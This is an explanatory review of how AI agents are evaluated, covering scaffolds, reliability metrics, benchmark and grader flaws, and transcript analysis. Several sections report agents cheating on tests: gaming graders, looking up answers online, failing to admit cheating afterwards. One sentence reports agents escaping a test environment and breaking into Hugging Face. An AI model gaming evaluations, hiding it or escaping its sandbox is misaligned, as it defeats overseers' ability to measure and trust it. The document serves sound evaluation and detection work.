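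Specialised scaffolds usually did better than a generalist one. The team ran the same models in scaffolds made for particular benchmarks and in a generalist scaffold it had built from smolagents, the library that Zhu and colleagues recommend as a common standard. The specialised scaffold won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research, and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The generalist scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

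Princeton University's *HAL* website now lists 26,597 runs, but the team has paused adding models while it works on reliability, so the rankings no longer include the newest models. The best agents listed for each benchmark all use models from 2025, the most recent being Claude Opus 4.5.

### Twelve measures of reliability

The reliability work first appeared as a preprint in February 2026. It covered 14 models and, according to Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, more than 500 benchmark runs, each a full pass through a set of tasks. The final version covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Rabanser and colleagues took their categories from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people and engineers do not accept good average performance as proof that a system is dependable.

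| Group | Metrics | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, choice of actions, order of actions, resources used | Run each task five times under the same conditions |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed environment, rephrased instructions | Compare accuracy with and without the disturbance |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Ask the agent after each task how confident it is |
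| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | Have a language model check the agent's behaviour against a list of rules |

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task's score is (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all of them succeed or all of them fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore score very differently. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while one that solves every task three times out of five scores 0.04. The first agent's owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

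Prompt robustness is accuracy on rephrased instructions divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when "cancel my subscription" becomes "end my plan" scores 0.90.

The Brier score measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. For each task, the evaluator takes the difference between the confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is 1 minus the average of the squared differences. An agent that reports 90% confidence on a task gets 0.99 for it if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails. An agent that always reports 50% gets 0.75 regardless of its results, so 0.75 is a useful baseline.

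Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. A violation counts even if it causes no harm. To get an overall safety score, the team multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations and subtracts the result from 1.

Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows how much a model's scores can differ between measures. The small 2024 model completed 20.5% of the airline tasks in tau-bench. Its outcome consistency was 0.76 because it failed steadily, and its robustness was 0.98 because rephrasing made little difference. Its Brier score was 0.38, far worse than it would have got by reporting 50% confidence every time. It broke at least one rule in 64% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.70, which gives a safety score of 1 − 0.64 × 0.70, or 0.55.

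Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average would hide the failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

Their main finding is that reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents coped well with failing tools but were often sensitive to rephrased instructions. They tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Calibration improved, meaning that agents' stated confidence came closer to their real success rate, but they did not consistently get better at telling which tasks would fail. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger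 models have more ways to approach a task.

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy needs qualifying. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists 15 agents, with accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The two measures have a correlation of about 0.92, so more accurate agents are usually more reliable as well. Their scales are also hard to compare, because even the least accurate agent scores 0.69 for reliability and has little room to rise.

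The scores for the individual groups are better evidence for measuring reliability than the total score is. Predictability accounts for most of the difference between weak and strong agents, with scores from 0.43 to 0.84. All the agents score above 0.8 on robustness. Consistency has little relation to accuracy, so a buyer could not have predicted it from the accuracy figures. An agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.76 on consistency, and one with 71.1% accuracy scores 0.72.

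The preprint also contained an error that made agents look less consistent than they were. Its formula gave zero to any task with mixed results across the five runs, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers noticed the error, and the team corrected the formula. The team also added newer models and closed several ways for agents to look up GAIA's answers. The general trend remained. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

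Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark, so they can't tell whether inconsistency comes from the model or from the scaffold. This limitation matters especially to the case for scoring whole systems. They plan to test Claude Code and Codex. They also set the temperature to zero where they could, which may make agents look steadier than they are in normal use.

Measuring reliability separately would be redundant for an agent that never fails, since such an agent is automatically consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that new benchmarks get harder as models improve. They also let users leave out measures that don't suit the purpose, because consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, even though it would score well on consistency.

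How much reliability a buyer needs depends mostly on who checks the work. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can be useful if a programmer reviews its changes. The same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that issues refunds without supervision. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability as dimensions for agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory.

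### What a poorly suited setup hides

Supporters of system-level testing also argue that a low score is hard to interpret without elicitation, which means adjusting the setup to bring out the model's best performance. When an agent completes a task without cheating, it shows that the model can do the task in at least one setup. When an agent fails, the model may lack the ability, or the prompt, tools or budget may have kept the model from using it.

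A shared scaffold can even reverse a ranking. If model A can solve 80% of tasks in its best setup and model B can solve 70%, a scaffold that lowers A's score by 20 points and B's by five would put B ahead, 65% to 60%. The evaluator would then wrongly conclude that B is more capable, despite testing both models under identical conditions.

On CORE-Bench Hard, a scaffold that suited the models of early 2025 had become a handicap within the year. HAL's specialised scaffold for the benchmark, CORE-Agent, had beaten the generalist scaffold in most comparisons, and its best result was 51.1%, with Claude Opus 4.1. The HAL team later ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, which scored 77.8% by automatic grading and 95.5% after people corrected grading errors. The team wrote that this "drastically outperforms" its own scaffold and declared the benchmark solved. The grading corrections account for almost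 18 points, so the new scaffold does not explain the whole rise. The run cost $87, compared with $412 for the best CORE-Agent result.

The effect is not always so large. METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own general scaffolds. An evaluator has to try more than one setup to find out how much the choice matters in a given case.

Government bodies give similar advice. The *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, separates how a model produces answers from how evaluators grade them. Evaluators should always grade every model the same way. They should also use the same prompts and settings when they want to know how models respond to a particular prompt, but when they want to know what a model is capable of,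 they should find conditions that suit it. The guide mainly covers testing models without scaffolds, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

An evaluator who keeps adjusting a setup may end up fitting it to the test. The guide therefore recommends tuning on one set of tasks and reporting results from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Agent benchmarks are often so small that this split leaves few tasks for the final score. The original airline part of tau-bench, for example, has 50 tasks, which would leave only 10 to 15.

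Fairness is harder to ensure because a company knows its own model well and can spend months on its scaffold, while an outside evaluator may have a week for each model. The guide's requirement to record every setting tried lets readers see this difference in effort but does not remove it.

### Scores that expire and credit that is hard to assign

Critics object that system-level scores go out of date with each software update, which is why *Claw-Eval* excludes commercial coding products. Prices change too. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release, which could move it onto a cost-accuracy frontier without any change in what it can do.

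Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 that evaluators publish input and output token counts along with the cost, so that anyone can recalculate the cost when prices change. An agent that reads 2 million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $37.50 at Claude Opus 4.1's launch prices of $15 and $75 per million. If both prices halved, the same tokens would cost $18.75. HAL draws its frontiers in tokens as well as dollars, and Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier for one.

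Software updates are harder for supporters of whole-system scoring to deal with, because an update can change a product's score. Supporters reply that a buyer wants to know how the current product performs, so the score should change when the product does. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, which would also reveal whether an agent has become worse. Supporters can also argue that a fixed scaffold offers less protection than it seems to. While building HAL, the team found that some companies replaced a model with another version under the same name without notice, so a score for a bare model can also become outdated.

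The weak point of this reply is the expense. Evaluating one agent on HAL cost an average of $13 to more than $450, depending on the benchmark, and the team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected the run to cost about $20,000. Reliability tests multiply the cost, since more than 500 passes across 14 models and two benchmarks comes to about 18 for each model on each benchmark. Few evaluators could afford to repeat that after every update, and HAL's pause suggests that even a well-funded group has to choose between covering new models and measuring old ones thoroughly.

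The other objection is that a system's score doesn't show how much of the result is due to the model. This hardly matters to a buyer, but it is decisive for a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method works. Kapoor and colleagues partly concede this. They treat model evaluation as a scientific question with different needs from a purchasing decision, and advise against using dollar costs for it because prices fall over time and large companies can offer lower ones.

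Supporters can still learn something about the model by testing several models in several scaffolds, as HAL does on some benchmarks. HAL's data also allow a statistical estimate of how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to the results. But these tests may not produce a single ranking, because which model is ahead may depend on the scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, a test of navigating live websites, Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. Averaging results across the two scaffolds would give a score that doesn't match any setup in use.

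Even careful researchers can attribute a difference to the scaffold when the model may have caused it. Kapoor and colleagues cite two results from that benchmark as evidence that scaffolds change costs drastically. SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and BrowserUse with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577, while their accuracy differed by only about two points. But the model changed along with the scaffold, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been more expensive to run. Measuring how much of the ninefold difference came from the scaffold would require running the same model in both.

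## The case for checking tasks and graders before comparing scores

A fixed scaffold or a cost figure is of little use if the score itself is wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, considered an agent that returns an empty reply to every request in the airline part of tau-bench. It passes 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. (Yuxuan Zhu led this work. Pengyu Zhu, who led UniACE, is a different researcher.)

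Running both agents in one scaffold would not have exposed the fault. Repeated runs would even have made the empty agent look reliable, because it passes the same tasks every time. It would score a perfect 1 for outcome consistency on the scale that Rabanser and colleagues use, and because it costs almost nothing, it would also be on the cost-accuracy frontier. More runs would narrow the error bar around its score, but the score would still be meaningless. Supporters of a third view of agent testing therefore want evaluators to confirm, before comparing any scores, that a pass means the agent did the work.

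### Why a changed environment is harder to grade than an answer

On a multiple-choice test such as GPQA-Diamond, the answer key may contain a mistake or the code may misread the reply, but the model cannot change the key. More fundamentally, a model benchmark's questions may not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks for this problem.

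Suppose an agent has to move a passenger to a later flight, and the grader compares the airline's final database with a reference copy. If two later flights suit the passenger equally well but the reference contains only one, the grader fails an agent that books the other. If the grader checks only the booking, it passes an agent that also charged the passenger twice. And if the airline's rules forbid the change, the correct final database is identical to the original, so the grader passes both an agent that read the rules and refused and an agent that did nothing. This is how the empty agent passed so many tasks.

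The environment also introduces faults. A website may change after the benchmark's release, data from one run may remain when the next one starts, or the grader's files may be on the machine that the agent controls.

Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues sort these problems by which of two conditions they violate. Task validity means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability in question. Outcome validity means the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. A task that has a shortcut or is impossible violates the first condition, and a grader that passes bad work or fails good work violates the second.

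### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

The team turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies use or that won awards at conferences, on faults that other researchers had reported, and on its own experience of building benchmarks. Ten checks concern the task. They include whether the environment is fully reset between tasks, whether the agent is kept away from the answers, and whether an automatic solver can complete each task, which proves the task is possible. The checks on outcomes depend on the type of grader. For example, a grader that searches a reply for the right phrase should not accept a reply that puts "not" in front of the phrase or lists every possible answer. A third part covers reporting, including statistical significance and comparison with simple baselines.

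The team applied the checklist to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, tau-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. The team measured how some of the flaws affected scores. The table also includes CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark that the team used to try out repairs.

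| Benchmark | Ability tested | Fault | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline | Customer service | Doing nothing counts as refusing | 38% of tasks passed by an empty agent |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | Agent can alter the tests | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | Test inputs vary too little | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Using websites | Loose text matching and an unchecked model as judge | 1.4–5.2% too high |
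| OSWorld, Chrome section | Using a computer | Websites changed after release | 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | Grader accepted signs of an attack that had not worked | 33 points too high |

These figures measure different things. The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining AI-generated code that the benchmark had accepted, so it measures error in real results. The tau-bench and SWE-Lancer figures show what an agent could score without solving the tasks. A competent agent on tau-bench would earn most of that 38% legitimately, by recognising requests it should refuse, so its score is not 38 points too high. The fault mainly helps weak agents, which makes them look closer to strong ones than they are.

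The OSWorld error made scores too low rather than too high. Website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section, and the team found that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, an open agent, by 28 points. Those 13 tasks are 28% of the section, so the score could have dropped that much only if the agent would otherwise have solved all of them, which seems a lot to assume.

The team also scored each benchmark out of 100 on its website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The totals range from 94.1 for MLE-bench to 44.6 for KernelBench. They are a poor guide to how much damage a fault does, because each total is a plain average of the scores for the checklist's three parts, and every check within a part counts equally. SWE-Lancer, for example, got 80 for task validity even though its fault allows a perfect score for no work. How faults are classified is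 also uncertain, since the paper presents tau-bench's empty agent as a failure of task validity, but the website gives tau-bench full marks for task validity and deducts the points from outcome validity. The individual checks are therefore more useful to evaluators than the totals.

CVE-Bench is the clearest example of a benchmark being repaired. One of its graders looked for a particular command in the database log without checking that the command had run, which raised scores by 32.5 points. In trial runs, agents also succeeded suspiciously often at another type of attack because they could reach a server directly instead of going through the application they were supposed to attack. Blocking this route lowered success rates by 10%. The benchmark's developers have since released CVE-Bench 2.0, which closes further loopholes. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*,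 from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes plans to adopt it.

OSWorld's successor has a new environment and grading design (linked in Wilson, 2026, *What I learned from cheating clankers*), but it does not correct scores from the old version. When researchers went through tau-bench's transcripts in 2026, they found that its airline tasks still contained errors and ambiguities.

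### When a grading error changes a ranking

A faulty grader does not always spoil a comparison. Let *s* be the share of tasks an agent really completes, *m* the share of its successes that the grader marks as failures, and *f* the share of its failures that the grader marks as successes. Then:

reported score = *s* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *s*) × *f*

If *m* and *f* are the same for agents A and B, the difference between their reported scores is:

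(1 − *m* − *f*) × (*s* of A − *s* of B)

If a grader wrongly fails 10% of successful attempts and wrongly passes 10% of failed ones, agents that complete 70% and 60% of tasks score 66% and 58%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the better agent still leads. Grading errors that affect all agents equally make differences harder to see, but only errors that affect some agents more than others can reverse their ranking.

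Even small grading errors can change rankings when leaderboard scores are close. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work on SWE-bench Verified, which found that agents had passed the tests with incorrect code changes on 5.2% of tasks. Correcting these results changed 24% of the top 50 places.

Cheating is the most obvious reason for *f* to differ between models. Suppose model A can solve 60% of tasks and never cheats, while model B can solve 50% and cheats successfully on 30% of the tasks it can't solve:

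score of A = 60%

score of B = 50% + 0.30 × 50% = 65%

B now leads by five points, although it can do less. Running more tasks in the same scaffold would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Marking the cheated runs as failures gives the right answer here, 60% to 50%. But suppose B instead takes a shortcut on a random 30% of all tasks before trying to solve them. Its score is again 65%, with 30% from shortcuts and 35% from solving half of the remaining tasks. Marking the shortcuts as failures would leave it with 35%, well below the 50% it can solve. An evaluator who wants to measure ability should therefore close the shortcut and rerun those tasks, but may reasonably leave them as failures if the aim is to learn how far to trust the agent.

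### How agents earn credit without doing the work

In a December 2025 write-up, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI divided cheating in agent tests into two types. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, usually on the internet or in files left in the environment. Because this happens during the test, it can affect even a model that never saw the benchmark in training. In grader gaming, the agent produces something that satisfies the automatic grader without completing the intended task. Their definition of cheating depends on what the evaluator meant to measure, not on whether the model broke a stated rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong.

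CAISI searched its old transcripts for both types and had people confirm each case. The shares of runs that succeeded by cheating were small, but they are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
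| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These averages hide differences between models. CAISI's detailed results show that all the grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which passed 5 of 498 tasks that way, raising its score by about one percentage point. Grader gaming did not affect the other four models' scores, though one of them, o3, passed two tasks by looking up newer versions of the code. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret text that proves success on Cybench, and none succeeded.

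Newer models have cheated at much higher rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every transcript. The models passed 41.5% of runs on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so about 15% of all runs passed by cheating, compared with CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench. One model did not cheat at all, while others scored up to five times what they earned without cheating. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating overall but did not end it, and a few models cheated more.

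*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes transcripts from HAL, the Princeton group's leaderboard, in which web agents went to a benchmark's own dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. CAISI's *Background* mentions a similar finding by Scale AI, a company that also tests models. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, performance fell by about 15%, though some of that drop may come from losing legitimate material on the site.

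In a far more serious case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched publicly in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks beyond cybersecurity, with results for 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Models from the same company also differ, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

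Subtracting these rates from a model's score on another benchmark would be wrong. Gray Swan counts behaviour that would not always raise a score, such as freeing space on a shared system by deleting a file another team was using. The rate also depends on how many shortcuts a benchmark leaves open. But the rates range from under 1% to over 60%, so an evaluator can't safely assume that cheating affects all models equally.

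### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators have to read transcripts of what the agent did to find most of these problems. A table of passes and failures doesn't show them, and asking the agent is not reliable. CyberScoop reported that when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, all of them attempted to cheat and did not reliably admit it afterwards. The models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning either.

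Kirgis and colleagues argue that no agent evaluation is credible without this step. They read hundreds of transcripts from well-known benchmarks and leaderboards and compared their findings with reports by METR, UK AISI and others. Many of the faults they list make agents look worse than they are, so an evaluator who looked only for cheating would correct scores only downward. Errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks in some studies, and a scoring bug in a METR test set lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. UK AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* also found refusals and faulty tool use in a review of 6,390 transcripts.

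The main case study is the airline part of tau-bench, scored with pass^5, which counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks, including mistakes by the simulated customer, had made the leading agents' results on this measure almost 50% too low. Requiring five successes magnifies small faults. If the simulated customer ruined one attempt in ten at random, a perfect agent would succeed five times in a row only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Much of the inconsistency measured with repeated runs may therefore come from the test rather than the agent.

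People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators use language models to search them. At first, CAISI's reviewer models flagged too much, such as every internet search. Staff then checked the flagged passages and refined the models' instructions. The models became much more accurate once CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several reviewer models because each makes occasional mistakes.

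The purpose of a search determines how thorough it must be, which is why *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) puts defining that purpose first. An evaluator who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database needs a search that misses nothing, and can check the few hits by hand. To compare cheating rates between models, the evaluator also has to know how often the search misses cheating and how often it flags runs without any, because a reviewer that detects one model's shortcuts more easily than another's would bias the comparison.

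Transcripts can also reveal that two evaluators ran the same benchmark under different conditions. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned only from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a preferred setting. CAISI now runs coding tests offline. For cybersecurity tests, it lets agents install software and visit approved sites, because a complete ban would also block legitimate work.

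### Building better graders and rubrics

Many newer benchmarks include tasks whose output no simple program can grade, such as a financial model or a consultant's report. Their graders use a rubric (a list of separate criteria), and a language model often decides whether the work meets each one. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, December 2026) treats rubrics as one of the two main engineering problems in building agent benchmarks. The other is the environment, which needs working tools, a clean state for every run and protection against tampering.

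Steunebrink classifies each criterion on four axes: evaluation surface, verification mechanism, scoring semantics and criterion origin. For example, a criterion might require the sales forecast in a report to match the client's spreadsheet. The surface is what the grader examines, here the finished report rather than the steps the agent took. The mechanism might be a program that compares the numbers or a model that reads the text. The scoring semantics determine how the verdict affects the score, such as whether a wrong forecast loses one point or fails the whole report. The origin is where the criterion came from, such as an expert in the field. Because the axes are independent, a benchmark builder can replace an unreliable model judge with a program without changing what the criterion requires or how much it counts.

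The paper combines this scheme with fairness rules and two kinds of checks. The first is a pilot in which human judges mark the same work, which shows whether the rubric gives the marks people would give. The second uses control submissions, whose correct marks the builder already knows. An empty control submission would have exposed the fault in tau-bench before its release.

Steunebrink also recommends that experts write or specify the tasks, that the tasks have real value to businesses, and that the results include diagnostic detail as well as an average. These recommendations follow from the faults that earlier audits found. The paper illustrates the recommendations with two benchmarks, one for software engineering and one for management consulting.

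Automatic graders do not yet match human judgement. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses the F1 score to compare four automatic graders with human verdicts on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment banking tasks. The F1 score combines the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of true positives that it finds. The paper's own grader, Gandalf, scored 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash, and the strongest existing grader scored 0.852 at five times the cost. If both parts of the F1 score are equal, 0.864 means that about one positive verdict in seven is wrong. With GPT-5.4 models, Gandalf improved the F1 score by more than 0.12 over the existing graders. Changing the model behind the grader can therefore shift scores even if the rubric and the agents stay the same.

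*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), which Hugging Face published in November 2026, includes a worked example. According to a Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), the example asks an agent to fit curves to computer-generated spectra of graphene, a form of carbon, and report how defective the material is. The builders wrote a short script that skipped the fitting and estimated the answer from the heights of the peaks. It got the expected result on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the final number would have given it full marks. The builders therefore added a check on the fitted curves. The transcripts also showed that 11 of the 13 failures by one model, gpt-oss-120b, came from missing result files and only two from bad fits.

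### The cost of checking, and when to stop

One objection is that thorough checking takes a lot of work and never ends. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, shows how much work can be involved. About 400 tasks passed its automated checks, but the team accepted only 26, each approved by three human reviewers. The grader runs separately from the agent's workspace, and the team confirmed that an empty submission gets the lowest score and that the unchanged starting solution gets the expected one. The team also told agents to maximise their scores on each task, to see whether they would find a way to avoid doing the work.

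OWE-Bench rejected some tasks because leading agents already do them well, not because they were faulty. Steunebrink also recommends this practice. It keeps the benchmark informative for longer, but the scores describe performance on a selection of hard tasks rather than on ordinary engineering work. With only 26 tasks, chance also has more influence on the average score.

Even this much work doesn't keep a benchmark sound permanently, because websites change and more capable agents find shortcuts that the builders did not foresee. Kirgis and colleagues argue that since no design can anticipate every shortcut, someone has to read the transcripts of what each new agent did. They add that this costs far less than running more evaluations, because the runs have already taken place.

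Partial checking is also much more useful than none. Running an empty agent costs almost nothing and would have exposed the largest known fault in tau-bench. Under the checklist, benchmark builders who can't remove a fault should estimate its effect and publish the estimate so that readers can allow for it.

A sample of transcripts can provide such an estimate. If an evaluator reads *n* randomly chosen passing runs and finds no false passes, the true share of false passes is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, assuming the evaluator would recognise one. Sixty clean transcripts give a limit of 5%. False passes then add at most three points to a score of 60%, which is small enough to trust a 20-point lead but not a two-point lead. To reduce the limit to one point, the evaluator would have to read 180 passing transcripts for that agent and for each agent ranked close to it.

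## How much of a score comes from the model and how much from its setup

Supporters of a fixed scaffold and supporters of whole-system testing disagree partly about how much a scaffold's effect varies from model to model, which researchers can estimate.

Public leaderboards provide little direct evidence on this question because most models appear in only one scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) covers 168 results that teams submitted to SWE-bench Verified between October 2023 and September 2026. Of the 111 models, 93 appear in a single scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with a single model. When a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, no statistical method can separate their effects. Only 35 results, covering 10 models and 10 scaffolds, overlap enough to form a connected group.

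### A formula for the reliability of a ranking

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies generalizability theory, a method from psychological and educational testing, to agents. When several examiners mark the same essays, the method estimates how well the ranking of the pupils would hold with other examiners. Here, models replace the pupils and scaffolds replace the examiners.

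The method works with variance, which measures how widely values spread around their average. Four kinds of variance matter for ranking models:

- Model variance, σ²_M, is large when some models do better than others across all tasks and scaffolds.
- Model-by-task variance, σ²_IM, is large when each model has its own strong and weak tasks.
- Model-by-scaffold variance, σ²_MA, is large when scaffolds suit some models much better than others.
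- Residual variance, σ²_e, covers everything else, including chance differences between runs.

If every model attempts n_i tasks in each of n_a scaffolds, then:

ranking reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i × n_a))

The numerator is the difference between models that the evaluator wants to measure. The denominator is that difference plus the variation that could put models in the wrong order. Adding tasks reduces the model-by-task and residual terms, but only adding scaffolds reduces the model-by-scaffold term. The formula leaves out task difficulty and average scaffold quality because they shift all models' scores equally and so don't change their order.

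Reliability is the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the average scores they would get across all similar tasks and scaffolds. It ranges from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, the model variance is 1, the model-by-task variance is 2, the model-by-scaffold variance is 0.5 and the residual variance is 3.29.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Calculation | Reliability |
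|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 1 / (1 + 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.033) | 0.76 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.008) | 0.79 |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 1 / (1 + 0.04 + 0.083 + 0.011) | 0.88 |

Tripling the number of scaffolds makes the ranking considerably more reliable and takes fewer runs than quadrupling the number of tasks, which barely helps. With only two scaffolds, reliability could not exceed 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.80, even with unlimited tasks.

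Because a run either succeeds or fails, Hardy and colleagues measure differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Their statistical model fixes the residual at π²/3, or about 3.29, on that scale.

Ranking whole systems requires a different calculation, because the quality of the scaffold and its fit with the model are now part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose that in the same case the scaffolds themselves have a variance of 0.5 and a scaffold-by-task variance of 1. With 50 tasks, the reliability of a ranking of systems is:

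(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + (2 + 1 + 3.29)/50) = 0.94

The same results can therefore support a very reliable ranking of systems and a much less reliable ranking of models.

### Reliable rankings of systems, unreliable rankings of models

Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 30,859 runs. Of these, 29,923 come from the HAL leaderboard and cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The rest come from Harbor Index, a collection of difficult tasks from many agent benchmarks.

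| HAL benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| tau-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
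| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Reliability ranges from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking systems but from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would increase the reliability of model rankings most on tau-bench Airline, by 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, the increase would be only 0.005.

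The figures for systems are high partly because scores differ so much between scaffolds that the systems are easy to rank. For example, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that HAL reports 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified Mini in one scaffold and 34% in the other.

The model figures seem to describe a ranking made in a single scaffold, even though each benchmark had two or three. The reported figure for GAIA is 0.318, which is close to the 0.34 or so that the formula gives for one scaffold using Hardy and colleagues' variance estimates, and well below the 0.51 or so it gives for two. If the figures do describe a single scaffold, they apply directly to the proposal to rank models in one shared scaffold. They also suggest that adding a second scaffold would improve GAIA's ranking far more than adding tasks would.

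Two or three scaffolds are very few for estimating how scaffolds in general affect models, and many models ran in only one of them. On USACO, 13 models ran in a total of 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so at most one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, at most two of 24 did. The estimates for these benchmarks therefore depend heavily on statistical assumptions about the missing combinations.

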